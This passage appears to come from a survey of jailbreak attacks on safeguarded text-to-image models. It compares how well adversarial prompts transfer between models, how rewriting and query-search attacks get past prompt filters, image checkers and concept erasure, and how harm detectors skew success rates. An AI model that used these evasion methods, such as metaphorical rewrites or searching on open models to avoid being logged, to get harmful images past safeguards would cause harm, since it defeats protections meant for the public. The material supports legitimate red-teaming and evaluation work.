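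The figures for violence also depend on the classifier used. Hsu and colleagues used Q16, an automatic classifier of inappropriate images that readily flags blood. The score on Erased Stable Diffusion was 66% when they built the concept's direction from blood-related prompts alone, and 54% when they also included prompts about firearms and robbery.

### The transfer table in Prompting4Debugging

Chin and colleagues tested the prompts that had succeeded on each safeguarded model on the others. Each row below is the model where they found the prompts, and each column is the model where they tested them. The diagonal is 100% because they counted only successful prompts.

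| Found on | Erased SD | SLD Max | SLD Strong | Negative prompt | Plain SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 100% | 95% | 97% | 62% | 81% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 18% | 100% | 83% | 31% | 56% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Strong | 19% | 72% | 100% | 18% | 47% |
| Negative prompt | 41% | 71% | 71% | 100% | 90% |

Prompts found by attacking Erased Stable Diffusion transfer best, succeeding on the other three safeguarded models 85% of the time on average. Erased Stable Diffusion is also the least vulnerable to prompts from the other three, which succeed on it 26% of the time on average. The pattern also holds for the second version of the attack, with averages of 80% and 31%.

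A direct attack, however, succeeded more often on Erased Stable Diffusion than on any of the other models, so it looks robust only when tested with prompts built on other models. The asymmetry probably arises because a prompt has to avoid the concept's usual phrasing to get past edited weights, which also keeps it away from the concepts that the steering methods suppress. A prompt that only gets past the steering may still use phrasing that the edited weights no longer connect with nudity.

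Chin and colleagues built the negative-prompt model on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the others on version 1.4. The two versions have different text encoders and training images, so the drop from 95% or more to 62% in the top row may come from either of these differences or from the negative prompt itself.

In the last column, fewer than half of the prompts found on Safe Latent Diffusion's Strong setting produced nudity on plain Stable Diffusion, even though plain Stable Diffusion has no safeguard. The search evidently finds prompts that are partly specific to the model it runs on.

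Using the safeguard during the search sometimes made the attack less successful. When Chin and colleagues turned off Safe Latent Diffusion's steering during the search and turned it back on for the test, the success rate of one version of the attack rose from 26% to 41% at the Max setting and from 34% to 50% at Strong. They call this "information obfuscation", meaning that the steering keeps the search from finding prompts that would work even with the steering on. An attacker with access only to the unprotected model would have done no worse against these models.

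About a third of the prompts Chin and colleagues found worked on all four safeguarded models. They tried a set of these universal prompts on three other generators, where 56% succeeded on SDXL, 31% on Midjourney and 9% on DALL-E 3. Because they chose prompts that had worked on all four models, an ordinary prompt from the same attack would presumably do worse. They don't report how often plain requests succeed on the three systems.

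### Transfer to unknown erasure methods

Zhang, Jia and colleagues ran a smaller transfer test. They computed prompts on Erased Stable Diffusion, built on version 1.4, and tried them on models from which Forget-Me-Not had removed nudity. UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts succeeded 82% of the time on version 1.4, 39% on version 2.0 and 49% on version 2.1. Prompting4Debugging's prompts had success rates within about two points of these. The researchers attribute the drop to version 2.0's training images, which its developers had strictly filtered for sexual content. Version 2's new text encoder could also explain it.

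The 82% is less impressive than it looks, because Forget-Me-Not erases nudity poorly. Hsu and colleagues measured a 38% success rate for unaltered prompts on a model of this kind, and *Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reported 56%.

Han and colleagues took on the harder task of restoring a concept without knowing how the developers had erased it. They give two reasons why solutions transfer poorly. A search on the original model tends to settle close to the vector for the concept's ordinary name, which is the region most erasure methods target. Searches on different erased models end in separate clusters, so a solution for one seldom works on another.

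Their remedy uses plain Stable Diffusion as a surrogate and alternates between finding a vector that produces the concept and training the surrogate to draw something neutral in response to that vector. Each round pushes the next search further from the concept's name, into regions that erasure methods are likely to miss. The table shows how often each attack restored nudity.

| Erasure method | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | Han and colleagues |
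|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing | 0% | 1% | 0% | 42% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 10% | 14% | 32% | 72% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 56% | 76% | 62% | 87% |
| Concept Ablation | 2% | 4% | 51% | 58% |
| Average | 17% | 23% | 36% | 65% |

Their attack is the only one in the table that worked against all four methods, but it produces a vector rather than a prompt. The attacker has to feed this vector directly into the model in place of a word's embedding, which is easy for someone running an open model and impossible for the user of a service that accepts only text. The extra freedom helps a lot with narrow concepts. When the erased concept was Barack Obama's likeness, the vectors averaged 56%, while both prompt attacks scored zero on every model. The search also returns a series of candidates, and someone still has to test which one transfers. The results mainly show how shallow erasure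 is, and are weaker evidence about adversarial prompts.

The low scores for UnlearnDiffAtk also need careful reading, because an attack that mostly fails on its source model can't show much about transfer. Han and colleagues computed its prompts on Erased Stable Diffusion, and even there it succeeded only 14% of the time, compared with 76% in the original paper. The two teams used different settings for the nudity detector, and probably different requests, but these differences hardly seem enough to explain the gap.

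### Why a shared text encoder helps

Suppose an attacker uses encoder E to find a prompt p whose embedding is close to that of a prohibited request r, so that E(p) ≈ E(r). If another generator uses the same encoder, its denoising network D receives nearly the same vectors for p as it would for r. With the same starting noise s,

D(E(p), s) ≈ D(E(r), s)

and the picture will be about the same, however the network works inside. The attacker needs to know nothing about D. Because developers usually take a pretrained encoder and leave it unchanged, this situation is common. Everything in Han and colleagues' table, for instance, derives from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its CLIP encoder.

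Yang and colleagues extend the argument to encoders that are similar but not identical. They computed prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tried them on SDXL and on Safe Latent Diffusion at its medium setting. The success rates given below are averages across three harm detectors.

| Prompts | Images per prompt | SD 1.5 (source) | SDXL | Safe Latent Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 4 | 83% | 74% | 77% |
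| MMA-Diffusion | 1 | 68% | 45% | 53% |
| Written by people | 4 | 61% | 7% | 33% |
| Written by people | 1 | 37% | 5% | 16% |

The human-written prompts come from a public collection of requests that tend to produce unsafe images. They nearly stopped working on SDXL, while the computed prompts lost much less of their effectiveness, so the computed prompts do transfer. To count as a success, a prompt also had to pass a simple keyword filter. Because the attack excludes sensitive words by design, these success rates measure what the images showed and are weak evidence of how well the prompts evade filters.

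Yang and colleagues infer that encoders with different structures learn similar spaces from similar training data, but they didn't test this. Their result may have a simpler explanation. SDXL combines two text encoders, one of which is the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the prompts may have worked through the encoder that the models share. The weaker transfer to Stable Diffusion 2 in the other two studies fits the idea that the encoder matters, but the training images also changed. None of these experiments changed only the encoder, so they don't settle the question.

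If the account is right, prompts computed on CLIP alone should work less well on newer generators. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use T5 alongside CLIP, and there is no particular reason to expect a string that resembles a prohibited request in CLIP's embedding space to resemble it in T5's.

Commercial services also have their own filters. Yang and colleagues took 30 requests on six themes, computed ten adversarial prompts for each, and counted a request as successful if any of the ten passed the filter and produced an image that matched the request. The success rate was 83% on Midjourney and 90% on Leonardo.Ai. The rates for individual prompts were often much lower. Of 50 prompts for sexual images, 11 passed Midjourney's filter and 2 (4%) produced such an image, while on Leonardo.Ai 32 passed and 19 (38%) succeeded. Prompts for gore succeeded more often, at 28% on Midjourney and 87% on Leonardo.Ai.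 Midjourney let through every prompt about a well-known person, and about half of those prompts produced the intended image, though an image of a celebrity isn't necessarily harmful.

Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and the video company Runway's Gen-2 blocked nearly all of Ring-A-Bell's prompts until Hsu and colleagues edited out the sensitive words, and by then the successful prompts were largely handmade. For nudity, each prompt took between 33 and 45 edits on average, more than the number of tokens it started with.

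### Wording that gives the prompt away

The computed prompts are mostly jumbles of word fragments, stray punctuation and unrelated names. Keyword lists don't screen for this, but other checks can detect it easily. One such check measures perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text a low probability. *Mirage* (2026), a study of attacks on image checkers, still lists high perplexity as a weakness of MMA-Diffusion's text attack. The survey by Zhang, Hu and colleagues adds that a grammar detector could catch nearly all the automated attacks of the time, except those that used a language model to write the prompt. But a service that rejected every odd-looking prompt would annoy its customers, since many people write prompts as strings of keywords.

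The survey describes two filters that avoid this problem. GuardT2I translates the jumbled prompt back into an ordinary sentence, then applies a keyword list and a classifier to the translation. Latent Guard checks the prompt's CLIP embedding, so it can catch prompts that work by matching the embedding of a prohibited request. However, most of MacPrompt's spliced words got past Latent Guard in 2026.

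The image half of MMA-Diffusion is similarly limited because, as *Mirage* notes, it relies on inside knowledge of the image checker. In Yang and colleagues' own tests, with four images per attempt, the altered photographs got past Stable Diffusion's checker 89% of the time but past two other checkers only 31% and 20%.

Today's services differ from the conditions in which these prompts' designers tested them. ChatGPT Images 2.5, for example, screens requests with a language model, and a string of fragments is unlikely to get through. Concept erasure, however, was still vulnerable in 2026, when MacPrompt defeated Erased Stable Diffusion without needing gradients or the model's weights.

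## Black-box attacks that search by query or rewrite with a language model

Black-box attacks do not need the target model's weights. Some query the target repeatedly and use its responses to guide the search, others use a language model to reword the request in ordinary English, and several do both.

### Searching by query

Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *SneakyPrompt*, built their attack on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. The program picks out the words most likely to trigger a filter and replaces each with an invented word assembled from CLIP tokens. It sends the new prompt to the target and calculates a reward:

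- reward = cos(E(image), E(request)), if the target returns an image
- reward = −k·q/Q, if the target refuses

Here E is a CLIP model on the attacker's own computer, q is the number of attempts so far, Q is the maximum number of attempts, and k is a small constant. The reward is higher when the image matches the original request more closely, and the penalty for a refusal grows as the attempts run out. After each response, the program adjusts how likely it is to choose each token.

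Similarity is also a constraint, because the search normally continues until the score passes a threshold. Getting an unrelated image past the filter isn't enough. This reward doesn't measure harm, although some later attacks reward harm directly.

SneakyPrompt needed fewer than 10 queries on average against Stable Diffusion's built-in image checker, while a brute-force search needed about 1,100. SneakyPrompt did equally well whether or not the attacker's text encoder matched the target's, presumably because its search learns from the target itself.

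DALL-E 2 was harder to attack. SneakyPrompt succeeded on 57% of requests, using about 24 queries on average. Yang and colleagues then sent the successful prompts again to see whether they still worked.

| Target | First use | Reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, keyword list | 100% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion, text classifier | 79% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion, built-in image checker | 100% | 69% |
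| Stable Diffusion, image classifier | 100% | 72% |
| DALL-E 2, undisclosed safeguards | 57% | 100% |

When a prompt is reused, a prompt filter processes the same text, but an image checker processes a new image. The perfect score on DALL-E 2 therefore suggests that its prompt filter did most of the blocking. The prompts were reused on the system they were built on, so these results don't measure transfer, but they do show that chance alone can lower a prompt's success rate by 30 points.

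The DALL-E 2 images also became less similar to real sensitive images when the prompts were reused. Yang and colleagues compared the two sets using the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when sets of images are more alike. The distance rose from 187 on first use to 243 on reuse, while harmless pictures of cats and dogs scored 299. The 100% pass rate therefore probably overstates how often the reused prompts produced the intended content.

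### Rewriting with a language model

A language model's rewrites would pass a dictionary check, unlike SneakyPrompt's invented words. The new wording is less like what a filter recognises but is meant to describe the same scene.

DACA, an attack from 2023, splits a prohibited scene into its visual elements and describes each one in harmless terms, according to Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models*. Their own attack, PGJ, asks a language model to find the unsafe words in a request and replace each with a harmless phrase for something that looks similar. If u is the unsafe word and v its replacement, PGJ looks for

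visual similarity(u, v) ≈ 1 and textual similarity(u, v) ≪ 1

A service can't simply ban the replacements, because they also appear in innocent requests. But it can be unclear whether PGJ's images are harmful, since they may show a harmless object that only looks like a prohibited one. An apparent wound can disturb people whatever the prompt said, while the harm from an image of something resembling an illegal drug is less clear. The attack success rate that Huang and colleagues use is really a bypass rate, so it doesn't show whether the images are harmful.

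*Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents MJA, an attack inspired by the party game Taboo, in which players describe a thing without naming it. One language model generates a figurative description of the prohibited scene, a second chooses an artistic setting that hints at how to interpret the description, and a third combines the two into a prompt. This produces several dozen candidate prompts.

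MJA then sends a few of these candidates to the target, fits a statistical model to the results, and next tries the candidate with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far. This favours candidates whose predicted score is high or uncertain.

On DALL-E 3, MJA needed about 7 queries per success, compared with 28 for SneakyPrompt. A classifier judged MJA's images harmful for 63% of requests, compared with 40% to 43% for SneakyPrompt, DACA and PGJ. With a multimodal model as the judge, MJA's rate was 78%. The test used only 40 requests, so these rates are rough.

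Zhang and colleagues also found a trade-off that affects most earlier attacks. Prompts that stay close to the prohibited concept work well against safeguards inside the generator but badly against prompt filters. For example, Ring-A-Bell succeeded 85% of the time against SAFREE, which alters the sampling to avoid unwanted concepts, but only 4% of the time when a text classifier screened the prompts. MJA's rates were 79% and 80%.

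When four language models rated how likely a prompt was to be sexual, explicit requests scored near 1, harmless ones near 0, and MJA's metaphorical prompts mostly in between. A strict service could refuse everything in that middle range, but it might also block artists' prompts. The test doesn't show how many, because its harmless prompts were cleaned-up versions of explicit requests, not ordinary figurative writing.

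### MJA's prompts on newer generators

Zhang and colleagues built prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, protected by a text classifier and an image checker, then sent them to Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX with the same two filters. Each cell below gives the bypass rate, followed by the attack success rate according to a classifier.

| Type of image | SD 1.4 (source) | SD 3 | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 99% / 68% | 80% / 47% | 81% / 51% |
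| Violent | 97% / 91% | 96% / 90% | 97% / 93% |
| Disturbing | 86% / 84% | 81% / 80% | 81% / 78% |
| Illegal activity | 95% / 69% | 96% / 58% | 96% / 52% |

Most of the prompts transferred, even though the newer generators add a T5 text encoder. This would be expected if the attack relies on the ordinary meaning of words instead of a quirk of CLIP. The success rate fell most clearly for sexual content. For illegal activity, it also fell when measured by the classifier, but barely changed when measured by a multimodal judge (72% on the source model and 70% on FLUX).

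The researchers attribute the losses to differences in how well generators infer what a metaphor implies. However, the bypass rates suggest another cause. The text classifier receives the same words in every test, so its result can't change. The fall in the bypass rate from 99% to about 80% for sexual prompts must therefore come from the image checker, which blocked 18 or 19 more images in every hundred. The success rate fell by about the same amount. The newer generators may have understood the metaphors and drawn pictures that the checker recognised.

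Chance may also explain some of the loss. MJA selects prompts that passed on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and SneakyPrompt's prompts lost about 30 points against image checkers even when the generator stayed the same. Sending MJA's prompts to version 1.4 a second time would have shown how much of the loss was due to transfer.

### Do stronger safeguards yield more portable prompts?

*Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay* (Chin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes ICER, a rewriting attack that stores successful and nearly successful rewrites and shows a few to the language model with each new request. To choose them, ICER counts the successes (α) and failures (β) of each stored rewrite, draws a random number for each from the distribution Beta(α, β), and uses the rewrites with the highest draws. This usually selects rewrites with a good record but occasionally selects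 others.

A new rewrite succeeds only if

harm(new image) ≥ τ and similarity(new image, original image) ≥ ρ

where the original image is the one that the unaltered request produced, and τ and ρ are thresholds.

Chin and colleagues ran the transfer test on four safeguarded versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4: Erased Stable Diffusion; Safe Latent Diffusion at its Max setting (SLD Max); Receler, which adds small trained modules that erase a concept; and AdvUnlearn, which retrains the text encoder against adversarial prompts. AdvUnlearn resisted direct attack best. ICER succeeded against it on 18% of nudity requests and 23% of violence requests, compared with 36% to 62% on the other three.

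The rows below are the models on which ICER found the prompts, and the columns are the models on which the researchers tested them. In each cell, the first figure is for nudity and the second is for violence.

| Found on | Erased SD | SLD Max | Receler | AdvUnlearn | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased SD | – | 54% / 41% | 32% / 48% | 17% / 23% | 8% / 6% |
| SLD Max | 46% / 59% | – | 31% / 52% | 22% / 22% | 8% / 12% |
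| Receler | 40% / 63% | 50% / 45% | – | 13% / 23% | 11% / 5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 34% / 40% | 45% / 34% | 25% / 35% | – | 14% / 20% |

Nudity prompts transferred most easily to SLD Max, where 45% to 54% of those found by attacking other models succeeded. Violence prompts transferred most easily to Erased Stable Diffusion. Prompts found by attacking AdvUnlearn were the most likely to work on every model (14.39% for nudity and 19.51% for violence). Chin and colleagues conclude that overcoming a stronger safeguard yields more robust attacks.

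On each of the other three models, though, prompts found on AdvUnlearn did worse than prompts from either of the other two sources, for both nudity and violence. They lead in the last column because they only have to work on three weaker models, while prompts found elsewhere have to work on AdvUnlearn, and at most 23% do. AdvUnlearn also yielded fewer prompts. The percentages imply that about 19 of its nudity prompts worked on all four models, compared with 24 to 28 from each of the other models.

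*AutoPrompt* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also tests the same four safeguards. It trains a language model to add a readable ending to a prompt. The method searches for endings that make the image resemble unsafe pictures and concepts, penalises banned words and unnatural phrasing, and then trains the model on the best endings. Its results for nudity look quite different from ICER's.

| Found on | Erased SD | SLD Max | Receler | AdvUnlearn |
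|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased SD | – | 59% | 41% | 10% |
| SLD Max | 44% | – | 40% | 11% |
| Receler | 45% | 73% | – | 11% |
| AdvUnlearn | 64% | 77% | 70% | – |

Here, prompts found on AdvUnlearn transfer best to every other model, just as the claim predicts. (A label in the published table names a different attack, but the percentages fit the numbers of prompts with which AutoPrompt succeeded.)

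The disagreement may come from how the requests were chosen. Chin and colleagues kept only requests that had failed on every safeguarded model, so the success rate without an attack was zero on all of them. Liu and colleagues selected requests separately for each model, apparently keeping those that failed on that model. Almost any request fails on AdvUnlearn, so the set selected for it could include many requests that produce nudity on the weaker models without an attack, in which case some of the apparent transfer would not be due to the attack.

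The two attacks also have different goals. ICER has to preserve the original scene, whereas AutoPrompt only has to make the image unsafe, so its endings can push almost any prompt towards nudity. Even a fixed, hand-written ending succeeded on AdvUnlearn 20% of the time, compared with 31% for endings from the trained model.

The claim that attacking models with stronger safeguards yields prompts that transfer better remains unproven. Prompting4Debugging, the gradient attack covered earlier, offers further evidence against it. Its most transferable prompts came from Erased Stable Diffusion, the easiest of its four targets to attack directly. A fair test would start with requests that fail on every model and compare source models on the same targets. ICER's model-by-model figures come closest to this, and they contradict the claim.

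### Attacks that need few or no queries

*Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents *PromptTune*, an attack in which a language model rewrites each request in a single attempt. The basic version asks an existing language model for a rewrite. The stronger version produces two rewrites of each training request, tests both on the guarded generator, and trains the language model to prefer the one whose image better matches the request.

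Against a text classifier, the basic version's bypass rate was 23% to 29%, depending on the set of requests, and training raised it to between 70% and 83%. The trained version needs no queries for a new request, but training it takes about 132,000 queries, one for each of two rewrites of 66,000 requests. Jiang and colleagues ran these on an open model, where they required only computing time.

The trained rewriter can also improve a query search by supplying its starting prompts. When SneakyPrompt started from PromptTune's rewrites, its success rate against the text classifier rose from 46–88% to at least 96%, and its average number of queries fell from 6–11 to 2–4.

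UPAM, which Peng, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Prompt Attack Against Text-to-Image Generation Models*, describe, also trains a rewriter, but it can learn even when the target returns nothing except refusals. It makes small random changes to the rewriter's parameters and checks which versions get an image through. If ψ stands for the current parameters, zₙ for a random direction and r for the size of the change, UPAM moves the parameters along

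g = (1/N) Σ Φ(ψ + r·zₙ) zₙ

where Φ is 1 if the target returns an image and 0 if it refuses. The sum includes only directions that worked, so each step makes a refusal less likely. If all N versions fail, UPAM increases r and tries again. A second stage brings the images closer to the request.

UPAM can save queries by doing most of its training on open generators and then adapting to the target with ten queries. This version succeeded on sensitive requests 18% to 23% of the time, roughly half the 36% to 43% achieved by a version that used about 180 queries.

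These results provide little evidence about commercial services or harm. The attacks targeted publicly released models in place of DALL-E, DALL-E 2 and Imagen. An image counted as a success if a matching program ranked the correct description first out of 100, and no one judged whether it was harmful. In another part of the test, the "harmful" categories were everyday objects such as kites and pizza.

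### Cost, readability and exposure

The table compares the attacks by how many queries they send to the target and how natural their prompts look. Lower perplexity means more natural text. The perplexity scores and the query counts for SneakyPrompt and MJA come from Zhang and colleagues' test on DALL-E 3.

| Attack | Queries to find a prompt | Queries in training | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | None | None | 14,550 |
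| SneakyPrompt | 28 | None | 1,000 |
| PGJ | None | None | 91 |
| DACA | None | None | 59 |
| MJA | 7 | None | 49 |
| ICER | Up to 30 | None | – |
| PromptTune, trained version | None | About 132,000 | – |
| UPAM | None | 10 or about 180 | – |

Rewriting takes little computing time. PromptTune's basic version took under four seconds per prompt on one graphics card, compared with 15 minutes for Ring-A-Bell and 22 for MMA-Diffusion. ICER took six to eight minutes per request because it also generates and judges images.

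In a separate test by Chin and colleagues, ICER's prompts had lower perplexity than the human-written requests it started from. A perplexity filter would therefore be more likely to flag the original requests than the attacks. To catch the attacks, a service would need to judge what a prompt means, and MJA's middling scores suggest that this is difficult even for strong language models.

Readability seems to matter more on commercial services than on open models. Chin and colleagues took 128 ICER prompts that had worked on all four safeguarded models and tried them on other models. The prompts succeeded 36% of the time on DALL-E 3 and 41% on Midjourney, compared with 8% and 3% for Ring-A-Bell's prompts. Ring-A-Bell's prompts succeeded every time on FLUX and SDXL, but that may not be evidence of transfer, because they often contain sensitive words and a generator without a filter may be responding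 to those words. The comparison also lacks a baseline of unaltered requests.

Natural wording can hide the purpose of a single prompt, but a service that keeps logs can still see one account submitting variants of a refused request. Peng and colleagues warn that defenders can easily detect repeated queries. Attackers can lower the risk of detection by sending fewer queries. One version of SneakyPrompt compares prompts on the attacker's own computer before sending them, which cut the average number of queries on Stable Diffusion from 9.5 to 2.2. However, its images matched the request less closely, and only 55% of its prompts worked again, down from 69%.

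An attacker can avoid this exposure by searching only on open models, as Chin and colleagues did with ICER before trying its prompts on DALL-E 3 and Midjourney. But the attacker then can't correct prompts that fail to transfer, as more than half of ICER's did.

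## How researchers decide whether an image is harmful

An attack's measured success rate depends on who or what labels the images. A single experiment can produce thousands of images, many of them unpleasant to look at, so researchers usually use software to label them and have people check a sample at most. Switching to different software can double or halve the success rate.

### The main detectors

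*Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) introduced Q16, one of the most widely used detectors of harmful images, originally to help people document large image collections. The name refers to question 16 in a standard questionnaire about datasets, which asks whether the data might offend, insult or threaten people or cause them anxiety.

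Q16 uses CLIP to turn an image into a vector v and compares it with two stored vectors, z₋ for inappropriate content and z₊ for acceptable content:

P(inappropriate) = exp(cos(v, z₋)) / [exp(cos(v, z₋)) + exp(cos(v, z₊))]

The image counts as inappropriate if v is closer to z₋. Schramowski and colleagues found the two vectors by encoding a pair of simple sentences with CLIP, then adjusting the results using the Socio-Moral Image Database, a set of images that 2,716 people had rated from morally bad to morally good. They treated 962 images with a mean rating below 2.5 as inappropriate and 712 with a mean above 3.5 as acceptable, and left out the rest. Q16 classified 96% of held-out images correctly, but this test also left out images with middling ratings, which are presumably the hardest to classify.

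On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, Q16 flagged 40,501 images. Gas masks, guillotines and revolvers were the most common subjects, but it also flagged hundreds of ticks and spiders. False alarms do little damage when a person reviews the flagged images, as Schramowski and colleagues intended. They advise against removing images based on Q16 alone, because it may mainly reflect the moral views of the people who rated its training images. When researchers use Q16 to measure how often attacks succeed, however, every false alarm counts as a success.

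*Unsafe Diffusion*, a 2023 study of image generators, introduced the multi-headed safety classifier (MHSC). MHSC also starts from a CLIP vector, but passes it to several small classifiers, or heads, each trained to detect one kind of content: sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful or political. Its training set consists of 800 AI-generated images, according to *UnsafeBench*, a comparison of detectors by Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024).

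NudeNet detects only nudity and doesn't use CLIP. Its developers trained a convolutional network from scratch on about 160,000 labelled real-world images. Researchers often pair it with Q16 and count an image as harmful if either one flags it.

LlavaGuard is a vision-language model adapted for moderation. It takes an image and a written safety policy as input, so an operator can change the rules without training a new model. Qu and colleagues trained a similar model, PerspectiveVision, on images paired with lists of prohibited categories. Sometimes they removed an image's category from the list and changed the correct answer to "safe". This trained the model to apply the list it was given rather than a fixed idea of harm.

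Researchers also ask general multimodal models such as GPT-4o whether an image is harmful, but the answer depends on how they ask. Qu and colleagues tested GPT-4V, an earlier model, using the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful images that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. GPT-4V scored 0.61 when they asked only whether an image was safe, and 0.68 to 0.71 when they supplied definitions of harm. They therefore asked three times in different words and took the majority answer. If the model refused to answer, they counted the image as unsafe. Judging 1,000 images cost about $20 and took 50 minutes.

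Researchers also trained the detectors on labels that reflect different ideas of harm. GPT-4V scored 0.99 on NudeNet's training data, but only 0.58 on MHSC's and 0.53 on the moral ratings behind Q16. "Disturbing" and "immoral" leave much more room for judgement than nudity, which people can define fairly precisely.

### How many harmful images the detectors catch

Jin and colleagues tested seven detectors on images from ten generators. People had labelled 6,000 of the images harmless and 5,439 harmful. A detector's true positive rate is the share of harmful images it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless images it flags.

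| Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% |
| MHSC | 53.5% | 4.2% |
| MHSC, fine-tuned | 54.7% | 5.8% |
| LlavaGuard | 44.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% |
| Azure Image Moderation | 21.4% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | 4.0% | 0.3% |

GPT-4o performed far better than the other detectors. LlavaGuard took more than 12 seconds per image, compared with about 0.2 seconds or less for Q16 and MHSC, and missed over half of the harmful images. The two commercial services almost never flagged harmless images, which helps them avoid annoying customers, but they missed too many harmful ones to be good measures of harm.

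Some of the missed images probably show things that a detector was not meant to catch. Jin and colleagues drew the requests from a pool in which more than a fifth of the harmful prompts concern copyright, political content or disinformation, and Q16's developers did not train it to recognise, for example, a company's logo.

With both error rates, a researcher can correct a detector's count. Let f be the share of images that the detector flags and p the share that are really harmful. The flagged images consist of harmful ones that the detector caught and harmless ones that it flagged by mistake:

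f = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Solving for p gives

p = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If a detector flags 20% of an attack's images, the estimated share that is actually harmful depends on the detector. For Q16, it is (0.20 − 0.0635) / (0.4095 − 0.0635), or about 39%. It is 32% for MHSC and 20% for GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's figure barely changes because its two kinds of error almost cancel out. Out of 1,000 images, about 205 would be harmful. GPT-4o would miss 28 of these and wrongly flag 23 others, so its total would be about right even though it mislabelled 51 images. Those errors would still affect a study of which prompts worked, not just how many.

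False alarms can also make prompts seem to transfer better than they do. If Q16 flags 20% of the images from the model an attacker used to build the prompts and 10% of those from another model, the prompts seem to keep half their effect. After correcting for Q16's errors, the rates are 39% and 11%, so the prompts keep only about a quarter of it. False alarms add a similar amount to both raw rates, which inflates the smaller one by a larger proportion.

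The correction makes the estimate less precise. In a test of 200 images, a flagged share of 20% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Dividing by the difference between Q16's error rates raises the margin to 16 points, compared with about 7 points for GPT-4o. If Q16 flags fewer than 6% of the images, the estimate becomes negative, and the result is consistent with there being no harmful images.

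### Why the error rates may not carry over

The formula works only if the detector's error rates are the same on the new images as in the original test. There are good reasons to doubt this for images from adversarial prompts.

One reason is the choice of harmless images. Jin and colleagues generated theirs from prompts selected for low harm scores, so most should be easy to recognise as harmless. A failed attack is more likely to produce an almost harmful image, such as a person in swimwear or a menacing scene without violence. UnsafeBench contains more such images because Qu and colleagues searched a web archive and a gallery of AI-generated art with unsafe keywords, so even the images they labelled safe often had something in common with unsafe ones.

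In UnsafeBench's hate category, Q16 wrongly flagged 17% of the safe images and correctly flagged 69% of the hateful ones. At these rates, Q16 flagging 20% of a set of images implies that only about 6% of the set is hateful. GPT-4V wrongly flagged 43% of the safe images in the same category. GPT-4o is a newer model, so the two aren't directly comparable, but its false positive rate of 2.9% on easy images probably makes it look more accurate than it is.

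Detection also varies widely with the type of harm. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* that Q16 flagged 89% of bloody images and 79% of those with weapons or fighting, but only 11% of explicit pornography. This may help explain why Ring-A-Bell's violence score was higher on blood-related prompts alone, since its designers also used Q16.

The style of the image matters too. The table shows F1 scores for sexual images in UnsafeBench.

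| Detector | Training images | Real-world images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's image checker | Undocumented | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| NudeNet | Real-world | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| MHSC | AI-generated | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4V | Undisclosed | 0.87 | 0.83 |

MHSC did better on AI-generated images, as its training data would suggest, and the other three did worse. Qu and colleagues noticed that detectors often missed nudity and violence in an artistic style, or in several small pictures arranged as a grid. To test this, they took real-world images that the detectors had classified correctly, used Stable Diffusion to give them an increasingly strong oil-painting style, and made grids of different sizes. Detection generally fell as the style became stronger or the grid finer. They discarded more than half of the originals because editing had changed what some of the pictures showed,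 which left only 17. The experiment therefore supports the explanation but doesn't reliably measure the size of the effect.

Several attacks, including MJA and some of the hand-written strategies, present a prohibited scene as art. If detectors tend to miss harmful content in paintings, they will undercount the successes of these attacks more than those of attacks that produce photographic images.

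Detectors can also respond to details that people can't see. Qu and colleagues made tiny pixel changes to correctly classified images, designed to reverse the classification. The strongest method made the detectors Q16, MHSC and NudeNet misclassify almost every image, though random noise of similar size had almost no effect on them. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, still classified 59% to 71% of the images correctly. High detector scores are therefore weak evidence of visible harm when a program has searched for them, as in some attacks that use averaged detector scores as a training reward.

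### The requests behind the images

Researchers usually start from a public set of supposedly harmful prompts, so errors can enter a study before anyone generates an image. One of the most popular sets is I2P, which contains 4,703 prompts that people had written for image generators. Jin and colleagues had human annotators relabel all of them.

The annotators judged 36.3% of the prompts to be safe or irrelevant. They assigned 35.1% to copyright infringement, a category missing from the original labels. The remaining 28.6% covered all other kinds of harm. Sexual content made up 2.6% of the prompts, down from 17.7% under the original labels.

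Harmless requests distort the two main measures. They raise the bypass rate because they pass a good prompt filter without any attack, and they lower the attack success rate because a faithful picture of a harmless request isn't harmful. If none of the safe or irrelevant prompts yielded a harmful image, even a perfect attack would succeed on only 63.7% of the set.

But the relabelling is limited too, because the annotators judged only the wording, and a prompt that reads as safe can still produce an unsafe image, as the Adversarial Nibbler competition showed. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by keeping only the prompts that produce the harm in question, as Prompting4Debugging did for nudity.

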